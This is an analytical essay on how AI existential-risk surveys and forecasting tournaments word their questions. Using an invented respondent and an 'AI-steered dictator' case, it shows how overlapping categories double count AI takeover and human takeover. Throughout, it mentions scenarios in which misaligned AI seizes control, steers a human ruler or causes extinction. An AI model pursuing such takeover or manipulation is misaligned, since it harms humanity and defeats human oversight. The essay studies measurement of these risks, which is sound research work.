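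Bensinger published respondents' comments, which show how some of them interpreted the questions. One answered 56% to the second question, taking the phrase about intentions to mean that AI does things that are systematically bad for the future, but would have answered 38% on a literal reading. This respondent noted that the people deploying AI might have bad intentions, in which case disobedience could be an improvement. Another answered 96% but would have said about 85% if "unintended" excluded deaths caused by deployers who simply didn't care. A third answered 50%, partly because the future might go badly if AI is not advanced enough, and gave about 15% for the narrower reading.

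The first question could also cover human tyranny. One respondent gave it 10% and the second question 5%, because a massive research effort might also prevent failures of coordination. The examples included nuclear war, climate change and "robust resistance to authoritarianism". This respondent may therefore have counted some AI-enabled human takeovers as failures of technical research.

These comments show that readings differ and that the difference can be large. The three changes to the second answer were 18, 11 and 35 percentage points, compared with a median answer of 30%. The comments come from too few people to show how common each reading was, and none concerns a dictator steered by AI.

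### Misuse and misalignment on one list

The August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers put misaligned AI and human misuse on the same list. Besides "other scenarios", it offered five ways in which AI might have led to an existential catastrophe:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
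- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and deliberate human actions in that war cause the catastrophe.
- One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI and cause the catastrophe.

The organisers wrote two rules to prevent overlap. The third scenario excluded any case where the first or second also occurred, and misuse excluded wars that would not have happened without developments in AI. But neither rule separated misuse from misaligned AI. A general who uses AI to overthrow a government is intentionally misusing AI. If that AI has hostile goals and uses his coup to gain control of the world, the first and last scenarios both occur.

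On a list where the answers should total 100%, a respondent who notices that an outcome fits two scenarios has to choose one or divide the probability between them. Overlap then distorts the comparison between causes more than the total. The invented respondent from the first section gave 10% to pure AI takeover, 6% to pure human takeover and 8% to mixed outcomes, or 24% in total. If she could imagine no other catastrophes, misuse would get 25% (6/24) with the mixed outcomes counted as AI takeovers and 58% (14/24) with them counted as misuse.

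Differences of this kind could account for some of the disagreement in the survey. For each of the five scenarios, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Two people who expect the same coup might appear to disagree completely because one calls it misuse and the other superintelligence. The share of the spread that comes from labels is unknown, and much of the spread may be ordinary uncertainty. Respondents' median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

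The option with the highest median was "other scenarios". Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. Respondents may also have used this option for futures that most readers would not call AI catastrophes. The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter noticed that this seemed to include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made that clear in the instructions. Respondents might therefore also have been dividing up different sets of futures.

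### Twenty-four risks that overlap

The longest and newest list is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

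If organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks and above 5% for the other six. The 24 probabilities must therefore add up to more than 18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%. Saeri and colleagues also give exact figures for the five risks with the highest average severity, all of them among the 18:

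| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

These five add up to 89.9%. Another 13 are at least 10% each and the last six are at least 5% each, so the total is at least 249.9%.

Such a total is coherent for risks that can come true together, though it would be absurd for outcomes that exclude each other. The sum of the probabilities is the number of risks that a person expects to turn catastrophic, here at least 2.5 of the 24. The sum is a poor guide to the chance that at least one does. That chance could be as low as 21.5%, if the other risks turn catastrophic only in futures where dangerous capabilities do. In those futures, an average of nearly 12 of the 24 risks would have to turn catastrophic. If the risks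 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 93%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that this chance is high, because they did not ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

The categories overlap partly because they come from a taxonomy that researchers built to sort 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The researchers placed each risk in the most relevant category, even if it also fit others. When the same categories become questions about the future, respondents are not told to choose one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and give the example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

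A dictator steered by AI fits at least four of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, manipulation and political strategy, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. "Power centralization" covers AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups. The third risk is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, for which the reported figures imply a probability of about 17%. The fourth is a loss of human agency, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's companion web page, defines to include AI making decisions that diminish human control. An expert who rated all four could count the probability of the same regime in each rating without being inconsistent.

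The 21.5% figure explicitly includes misuse by people, so it is not the chance of an AI takeover. The 18.0% figure is not the chance of a human takeover either, because it could include a world where AI companies cause $100 billion in losses, enough for a catastrophic rating, but nobody seizes power. On the scale for democratic harm, an authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", and only global democratic collapse or an authoritarian regime that cannot be dislodged counts as catastrophic.

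Comparing the two figures is also risky because different people supplied them. Experts rated only the risks they had chosen as areas of expertise, and people may choose to work on a risk because it worries them. Dangerous capabilities had 120 raters and power centralization had 80, while the number per risk across the whole list ranged from 34 to 163. The 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization. In the second scenario, in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the gap nearly disappears, with estimates of 12% and 11%.

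The answer format may have raised all 24 figures. An equal split among five levels of harm gives each 20%, so partition dependence would pull low probabilities of catastrophe up toward 20%. With λ at 0.25, an expert who believed the chance was 1% would answer 5.75%. Every risk could then pass the 5% mark even if its raters considered a catastrophe very unlikely. Nobody has measured λ for this panel, and seeing the other experts' reasons may have weakened the pull. Researchers could test for it by asking half of a similar panel for a yes/no probability of catastrophic harm and the other half for probabilities of the five levels. An equal split on a yes/no question is 50%, so a strong pull should make the first group's answers higher.

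## Single questions about extinction, disempowerment and loss of control, from 2022

A researcher can ask how likely AI is to lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing power, instead of listing possible causes. Each respondent gives one number and nobody has to add anything up, so a dictatorship steered by AI cannot be counted twice. It can still be left out if a respondent decides that the question doesn't cover it. Double counting also returns if someone adds the answer to a separate estimate of the risk of AI-enabled coups.

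### A narrower event with a higher probability

The best-known of these questions come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers a round run from June to August 2022 among researchers from two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers from six publication venues took part.

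Both rounds asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different versions of the question named different causes, and each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
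| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the question about control got the higher median and the higher mean in both years. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, noticed this at once. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the control figure was "weirdly more" than the general one, perhaps just because different people had answered and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

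Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should give the two groups the same beliefs on average, so a large enough gap between their answers must come from the wording. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, but there were more than six times as many respondents, so chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred. Grace's explanation was reasonable after the 2022 survey but is hard to maintain after the 2023 one.

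The unpacking effect is one possible cause, because the loss-of-control version names a specific way for things to go wrong. Another is that the two groups had different outcomes in mind.

Either way, nobody can use the two versions to separate AI takeover from human takeover. If we subtract the loss-of-control figure from the general figure to estimate the risk from people whose AI obeys them, the result for 2023 is 16.2% − 19.4% = −3.2%, which is impossible.

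The same problem affects a lower bound that AI Impacts' *FAQ* derives from the versions of the question. The *FAQ* argues that if some researchers give at least 5% for a narrower event, then researchers as a whole put the general risk at 5% or more. That is sound, but the same argument applied to the 10% median for loss of control puts the general risk at 10% or more, while the researchers asked directly about the general risk gave 5%.

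Almost all respondents in 2023 also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to outperform people at every task. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and gave the extremely bad outcomes a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Nearly the same people gave an average of about 16.6% across the three versions of the direct question. Some may not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad, for example if the AI rulers were kind. The format may also matter, because partition dependence leads people to give an outcome a higher probability when asked about it alone than when it is one of several in a list.

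AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts had not published its results on its blog by April 2026.

### Whether a dictator disempowers "the human species"

If one man used obedient AI to rule the world permanently, a respondent could argue that the human species had kept its power because a human still decided its future, or that it had lost its power because eight billion people no longer had any say. The outcome must also be "similarly permanent and severe", so she might include a regime whose AI keeps the ruler's chosen successors in office forever but leave out one that would probably collapse at his death.

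AI Impacts says it asked about more than extinction to cover scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", even if some people survive, which favours leaving the dictator out. But it gave this explanation in October 2025, so respondents in 2022 and 2023 could not have read it. Before running the survey, the team asked test respondents to think aloud about what the questions meant. It still lists uncertainty about exactly which outcomes respondents imagined as one of the survey's main weaknesses, and suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind.

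The invented respondent from the first section shows how much this can matter. She gives 10% to pure AI takeover, 6% to pure human takeover and 8% to mixed outcomes. Suppose all three outcomes would be permanent and she expects no other AI disaster on this scale.

| When she considers the human species disempowered | "AI advances" | "Inability to control" |
|---|---|---|
| When no human rules, even in name | 10% | 10% |
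| When no human has real control | 18% | 18% |
| When nearly everyone has lost power, to AI or to a person | 24% | 18% |

Pure human takeover counts toward the estimate only in the last row, and only for the version about AI advances, because a dictator with obedient AI has not lost control of it. But "human inability" could also mean the inability of everyone except the dictator, in which case the last figure rises to 24% as well. Mixed outcomes count when she considers who is really in charge, not just who holds the title of ruler.

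The narrower event could also have got the higher figure because people read the questions differently. The word "control" may prompt people to ask who really has it, and so to include the dictator steered by AI, while people who read only about "AI advances" may exclude him because a human still rules. Suppose everyone shared the invented respondent's beliefs, and everyone used the first row except two fifths of those asked about control, who used the second. The means would then be 10% and 13.2%, the same 3.2-point gap as in 2023, without anyone misjudging a probability. No published result shows whether this happened.

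About half the respondents, 1,345 people, were randomly assigned to rate how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. One scenario was authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 73% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. These ratings cannot be turned into probabilities, since Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. But respondents who had just rated this scenario might have left it out when they reached the question about extinction and disempowerment, thinking it belonged elsewhere. Anyone with the raw data could test this by comparing their answers to that question with those of the other half of the sample. A lower average among those who had rated the scenarios would be a sign of omission, though all eleven scenarios appeared together and any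 of them could have affected the answers.

Summaries that shorten the questions' wording add to the confusion. Grace's 2022 post called one result "x-risk" and the other "human extinction", although both questions used the same phrase. One commenter at first found the 5% and 10% unsurprising, because existential risk is broader than extinction, and saw the puzzle only after checking the questions.

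Anyone who combines such an estimate with another needs to know which row of the table the respondents used. If the invented respondent answers 24% here and 14% to a separate question about human takeover, adding the answers gives 38% and counts every human takeover twice. A survey before a 2026 summit on existential risk asked about "permanent human disempowerment", which has the same ambiguity.

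### Outcomes defined by deaths

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, avoided arguments about the meaning of disempowerment by defining outcomes by the number of people who die or survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together experts on the various risks and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction, which includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

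The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts, down from 6% at the start, and 0.38% among the superforecasters, down from 0.5%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Because the question defined extinction by a number of survivors, different readings of it are unlikely to explain much of the eightfold gap, and the two groups seem to disagree about what will happen.

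A death toll does not show who or what caused the deaths. Metaculus uses a "but for" test with the same threshold of 5,000 people. Under that test, a ruler who ordered his AI army to kill everyone outside his own circle would count, whether the AI obeyed him faithfully or had steered him into giving the order. The estimate would then include mixed outcomes exactly once, but it would also include purely human crimes. It would measure the risk of extinction *involving* AI, so it could not be read as the risk of extinction by misaligned AI.

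As in the Metaculus series on causes of catastrophe, a takeover without mass killing does not count, whether AI, a dictator or both end up in charge. A forecaster can therefore think extinction unlikely and takeover likely. Someone who put the chance of some kind of takeover at 24%, and expected one takeover in eight to end in extinction, would answer 3%, the same as the median AI expert.

Readers of the results noticed the gap. One asked why the tournament had left out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and a member of the institute's team guessed that the organisers had chosen extinction and catastrophe because they are easier to define precisely. Another asked future tournaments to add three outcomes:

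- *authoritarian takeover*, including AI that gives dictatorial power to a few people or strengthens existing dictators;
- *dystopia*, in which AI makes life worse for most people than it is today, with little chance of improvement;
- *permanent loss of control*, in which fully autonomous AI systems run the world and humans no longer have influence.

The reader remarked that dystopia might overlap with the others. It would, and authoritarian takeover and loss of control overlap with each other too, since a dictator steered by AI fits both. If the invented respondent considered every takeover a dystopia, she would answer 14% for authoritarian takeover, 24% for dystopia and 18% for loss of control. These add up to 56%, although she believes the chance of any of them is 24%. For three events A, B and C, the addition rule becomes

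P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

Her overlaps are 14%, 8% and 18% for the pairs and 8% for all three, so the rule gives 56% − 40% + 8% = 24%. To apply it to three events, the organisers would have to ask four extra questions about overlaps, compared with one for two events.

The institute tried a broader outcome in a follow-up project with 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Besides extinction, the outcome covered cases where AI, "either through misuse or misalignment", at least halved the population and greatly reduced wellbeing. Because a single question covers both causes, a catastrophe involving both is counted once. The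 worried group put the chance of this broader outcome over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. For extinction by 2100, their figures had been 25% and 0.1%. Both the definition and the deadline changed, so it is impossible to know how much each narrowed the gap, but Karger attributed the original disagreement largely to timing.

### How far the form of the question can move the answer

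The largest effect of wording in this literature came from how probabilities were presented, which is unrelated to who takes over. The institute recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them the chance of human extinction by 2100. The medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. It then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause, which is 750,000 times lower, and 1 in 30 million for AI.

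The examples and the answer format changed at the same time, and people who commented on the institute's announcement disagreed about which had mattered more. One blamed the format, because people usually see odds used for rare events such as winning the lottery. Another blamed the examples and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. Karger reported that when the institute removed its lowest example, several people chose the lowest that remained, which gives some support to the second view. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

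Experts would probably not change their answers nearly as much. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could leave estimates a thousand times lower. AI Impacts makes a stronger argument about its own respondents. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to enter 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest, whereas one would expect lower figures if reflection led people to tiny numbers. As of the 2024 interview, however, nobody had run the test on experts or superforecasters.

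The question format could therefore affect the size of an estimate far more than the treatment of mixed outcomes, which changed the invented respondent's answer by a factor of 2.4 at most. Comparisons between estimates may be less sensitive to the format. In the public test, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes before the format changed and 50% afterwards, although both medians had fallen drastically. This is weak evidence, since people who pick the lowest example for every question will give similar answers to all of them. But if a format changes the estimates for AI takeover and human takeover by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, so the treatment of mixed outcomes still matters when comparing the two.

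Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the version of the AI Impacts question about AI advances to survey the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%.

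Most of that difference probably comes from who chose to attend, but the question also differed. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, only two of which lay below 20%, although half of the AI researchers had answered 5% or less. Someone who picked a range at random would average exactly 50%, and the mean before the talk was 50.5%. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They note that this may have raised the estimates. It may also have changed which takeovers respondents counted. A chief executive who uses his company's AI to seize power fits the assumption, but a president who first seizes the company arguably does not, so a careful respondent could count the first takeover and leave out the second.

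## Outcomes written to exclude one another, from 2023

The answer to a single broad question doesn't show how much of the danger comes from people and how much from AI. From 2023, forecasters tried to estimate each share without double counting, either by defining outcomes that exclude each other or by placing smaller risks inside larger ones.

### A catastrophe that lasts a million years

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, exchanged arguments and forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports both groups' estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell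 from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. A stable dictatorship over a large population would not count, however long it lasted and whether a person, an AI or both were in charge. A population of eight billion is 8,000 times the limit. The economy would have to shrink by about 99% to fall below $1 trillion, which one participant thought would imply the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

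One reader estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of expected catastrophic AI takeovers, since the economy would probably boom afterwards and some people would survive. In one of the reader's examples, which comes close to a mixed outcome, AI systems gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually take control of that country, but spare its people because killing them would offend their human allies. A member of the institute's team replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to Toby Ord's, but had struggled to find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia.

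At least one participant shifted probability to outcomes the question didn't count. This person lowered a forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't die out immediately, and put about 10% on such a takeover. This drop accounts for nearly a fifth of the total fall in the concerned group's forecasts, though the participant may have been just as worried as before.

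The definition of a catastrophe was narrow, but AI counted as the cause under a broad rule, which required only that more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Like the "but for" test on Metaculus, this rule does not distinguish a tyrant's crimes from those of his AI. One sceptic, discussing a related question about the deaths of 60% of humanity, expected AI to be so widespread that it would probably play a major part in any such disaster other than an asteroid strike.

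### Eleven outcomes for 2100

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of eleven outcomes by 2100, which they intended to be mutually exclusive. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The medians were as follows, with the wording shortened:

| | Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
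| 1 | Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 2 | Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| 3 | Powerful AI causes extinction, but neither humans nor AI intend it | 3% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Humans using powerful AI, or the AI itself, reduce the population to less than half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | Powerful AI in use, wellbeing above 8/10 | 38% | 13.5% |
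| 6 | Powerful AI in use, wellbeing from 4/10 to 8/10 | 10% | 25.5% |
| 7 | Powerful AI in use, wellbeing below 4/10, primarily because humans intentionally use AI to cause great harm | 2% | 4% |
| 8 | Powerful AI in use, wellbeing below 4/10, primarily because of AI without intentional human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| 9 | Powerful AI exists but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| 10 | Powerful AI does not exist | 12% | 10% |
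| 11 | Other | 4% | 1% |

Wellbeing is the score that people in the median country give their own lives, which was about 5.7 in 2020–2022. Outcomes 5 to 8 apply only if the population has not fallen by half. These thresholds separate most of the outcomes, because the population and the wellbeing score can each be on only one side of a threshold, but no similar threshold separates harm by people from harm by AI.

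The catch-all answer, "other", is a weak measure of what the listed outcomes leave out. When a participant's first ten answers added up to exactly 100%, Rosenberg and colleagues recorded 0% for "other". Two concerned participants and five sceptics left it blank without reaching 100%, so the sceptics' median of 1% comes from only six people. Some sceptics also expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which Rosenberg and colleagues say does not fit their questions cleanly. The sceptics may have given "other" too low a probability, as the students did with the fault tree.

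### Where a steered dictator belongs on the list

A dictator steered by AI could fall under almost any of the outcomes, depending on what happens to his subjects. If the AI leads him to order the extermination of humanity, he intentionally uses AI to cause extinction and the AI intentionally causes it, so outcomes 1 and 2 are both true. Participants who are told that the outcomes exclude each other have to choose one, but they aren't told which. If the dictator and his AI kill most people and spare the rest, only outcome 4 applies. Outcome 4 combines the two causes, so this future is counted once, but the answers cannot show which cause was responsible.

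The wording for a miserable but living population comes closest to separating human takeover from AI takeover. The example for outcome 7 is a global surveillance state, and the examples for outcome 8 include misalignment and accidents. A cruel ruler whose AI obeys him clearly belongs under outcome 7. But neither outcome, read literally, covers a ruler whom AI has persuaded that mass surveillance protects his people. Outcome 7 requires an intent to cause great harm, which he lacks, and outcome 8 requires that the harm happen without human direction, but he gave the orders.

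A dictatorship may also fall outside the bad outcomes. If its subjects rate their lives at 6 out of 10, it falls under outcome 6 along with ordinary democracies, even if nobody can ever remove the ruler. If a chief executive seizes power with an AI that only his company may use, outcome 9 seems to apply, because the AI is not widely deployed. The outcome's description mentions coordinated human decisions and high costs as reasons for the limited use, so participants who gave it a high probability were probably not thinking of coups.

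The invented respondent from the first section gives 10% to pure AI takeover, 6% to pure human takeover and 8% to mixed outcomes. If she expects every takeover to leave people alive but miserable, with AI in wide use, she could answer 14% for outcome 7 and 10% for outcome 8, or 6% and 18%. Both pairs add up to the correct 24%, so, as in the 2020 survey, how she reads the outcomes affects the comparison between them but not the total.

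The same problem affects the published comparison. In both groups, the median for outcome 7 is higher than the median for outcome 8, but moving one percentage point from outcome 7 to outcome 8 would reverse the order. The concerned group's comparison for extinction is less sensitive to relabelling. If the medians of 12% and 0.5% were one person's answers, nearly half of the 12% would have to be mixed outcomes before relabelling them could make human misuse the larger risk.

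### The next thousand years

The 40% and 30% that Ezra Karger cited in his interview come from another question in the same survey. Participants estimated, for each of three periods, the chance that at least one of outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 would occur. They also estimated the chance that none would occur in the next thousand years. Either a halved population or very low wellbeing was enough to count.

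| When at least one of the six outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues obtained 40% and 30% by subtracting the medians in the last row from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics, making the groups look almost identical. Subtraction is safer because medians need not add up. Outcomes from different periods can also both happen. For example, a war could halve the population in 2090 and an AI could cause extinction in 2300. A participant who expected both would count that future in two periods, although it adds only once to the chance that something on the list happens.

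For 2100, the concerned group's medians for the six separate outcomes add up to 23.5%, but its median answer to the combined question was 35%. The sceptics' two figures are almost equal, at 7.56% and 7.6%. The unpacking effect should make the separate answers add up to more than the combined one, which is the opposite of the concerned group's result. That gap may come only from adding medians, which could be checked against the individual answers.

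Short descriptions of the 40% and 30% can mislead. One summary by Rosenberg and colleagues attributes the halving of the population to misalignment, although the question also covers people using AI to cause it. A reader who relied on the summary might add a separate estimate for tyrants who kill most of humanity and count those outcomes twice.

### When AI becomes the main force in the world

Some participants wanted to forecast AI takeover, but the institute found it hard to define. Rosenberg and colleagues instead asked when, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, and three sceptics answered "never".

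This statement covers a dictator steered by AI fairly well, because it concerns who determines the future rather than who holds office. But it also covers futures that few people would call a takeover. The reader who had criticised the definition of catastrophe objected that the statement could be true if people willingly deferred to AI advisers that represented their interests, slowly turned themselves into AI, or chose AI successors that shared their values. The institute's team agreed that the question was highly imperfect.

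The concerned group's answers suggest that this matters. Someone who gave both of its medians would see at least a 50% chance of displacement by 2045, but a 35% chance of any of the six bad outcomes before 2100. That person must therefore give at least a 15% chance to futures in which AI displaces humans and none of the six happens. The AI systems in those futures could be helpful advisers, or they could be hostile but leave people fairly content.

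The reader proposed asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. A second condition would be that either nobody had intended these systems as successors or the people who appointed them would later regret it. These conditions would exclude trustworthy advisers and include the systems behind a puppet ruler. Deciding whether the puppet's rule is also a human takeover would require a separate criterion.

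### Paul Christiano's nested estimates

Also in 2023, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, published estimates that fit inside one another:

- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI: 46%
  - AI takeover: 22%
    - by AI systems that humans build: 15%
    - by smarter AI that those systems go on to build: 7%
  - Most people die, but not because of AI takeover: 9%
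  - Humanity damages its future in some other way: 15%

Nesting prevents double counting because each new figure covers only futures that the others leave out. Christiano also put the chance that most people die within ten years at 20%, of which 11 points came from AI takeover and 9 from other causes. Adding this 20% to the 22% for AI takeover would give 42% and count the 11 points twice. The chance of either outcome is 31%, which is the 22% plus the 9 points from other causes.

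Christiano doesn't list human takeover separately in the 24 percentage points of risk outside AI takeover. His examples for the 9% are more destructive war and terrorism. His examples for the 15% are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. A dictator with obedient AI presumably belongs under permanent dystopia, or under the 9% if he kills most people. Such dictatorships could account for nearly all of the 24 points or nearly none.

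Christiano described AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and neither share our values nor care much about helping us. An outcome in which such systems steer a dictator belongs in the 22% for takeover if "govern" means holding real power, and in the 15% if it means holding formal office. The total is 46% either way, but what the 22% covers depends on the meaning of "govern".

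A total that counts only "irreversibly" damaged futures can leave out some dictators. In a comment on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a reader imagined a tyrant called Cyber-Caligula who rules for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. The commenter did not count this as irreversible damage, because the long-run future would still almost certainly be good. But the commenter suspected that most people would include him, because he is the kind of tyrant they imagine when they think of an irreversible dystopia.

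Christiano warned that his figures were rough and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The 46% covers ten years, but he gave no time limit for AI takeover. When a reader asked, he replied that almost all of the takeover probability fell within ten years.

Another reader responded with a different division, giving 31% to catastrophe, 36% to a good outcome and 33% to futures that would not fit any of the categories well. Of the 31 points for catastrophe, 24 were for AI takeover and the rest were for misuse. These figures match a calculation that sets aside the 33%, gives misuse a tenth of the remainder, and then gives AI takeover 40% of what is left. Because this calculation assigns misuse first, a coup that began as misuse and ended in AI takeover would count only as misuse. Someone who saw only the results would not know whether the coup had been counted as misuse or as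 AI takeover.

### Five worlds and one main cause

Computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), describe five possible futures. In "AI-Fizzle", progress soon stalls. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI transforms society as a tool under human control, mostly for good in the first and for ill in the second. In "Singularia", independent AI systems act like benevolent gods toward people, and in "Paperclipalypse" they cause human extinction. A dictator steered by AI with its own aims fits none of these descriptions, because the AI is neither a tool nor benevolent and the dictator's subjects are still alive.

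Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format from a 1995 paper on computational complexity, whose five worlds corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. They did not claim that their own worlds were mutually exclusive. They wrote that the future might be a mixture of the five or match none of them, and that some people might see Futurama where others saw AI-Dystopia.

Forecasters nevertheless turned the five worlds into a list on which the answers must total 100%. The table compares 230 people's forecasts on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) with undated prices from two play-money markets, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?*

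| World | Metaculus | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 38% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 18% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 9% |

A commenter on the first market expected that a dictatorship could "have an ai rule over itself forever", and counted this as AI-Dystopia. Direct evidence of how anyone classified a future close to a mixed outcome is rare, and other traders may have classified this one differently. In the first market, moderators will choose the winning world in 2150. In the second, the organiser will choose the closest world if none applies. This rule covers every future, but traders have to guess which world the organiser will consider closest to a steered dictator. The long wait for resolution also gives traders little reason to bet carefully.

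The Metaculus forecasts are all within about eight percentage points of an equal share, 20%. As in the 2020 survey, either partition dependence or real uncertainty could explain this. The Metaculus question closes much earlier than the markets and is due to resolve in 2050, so differences between the columns may reflect the deadline as well as the forecasters' beliefs.

Another way to count each future only once is to ask for the main cause of a disaster. In *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, traders on Manifold bet on what will cause a disaster involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. Traders put misaligned goals at 21%, use by bad actors at 18% and loss of control at 14%. The remaining nine options included weak safety protocols, a lack of global coordination and "other".

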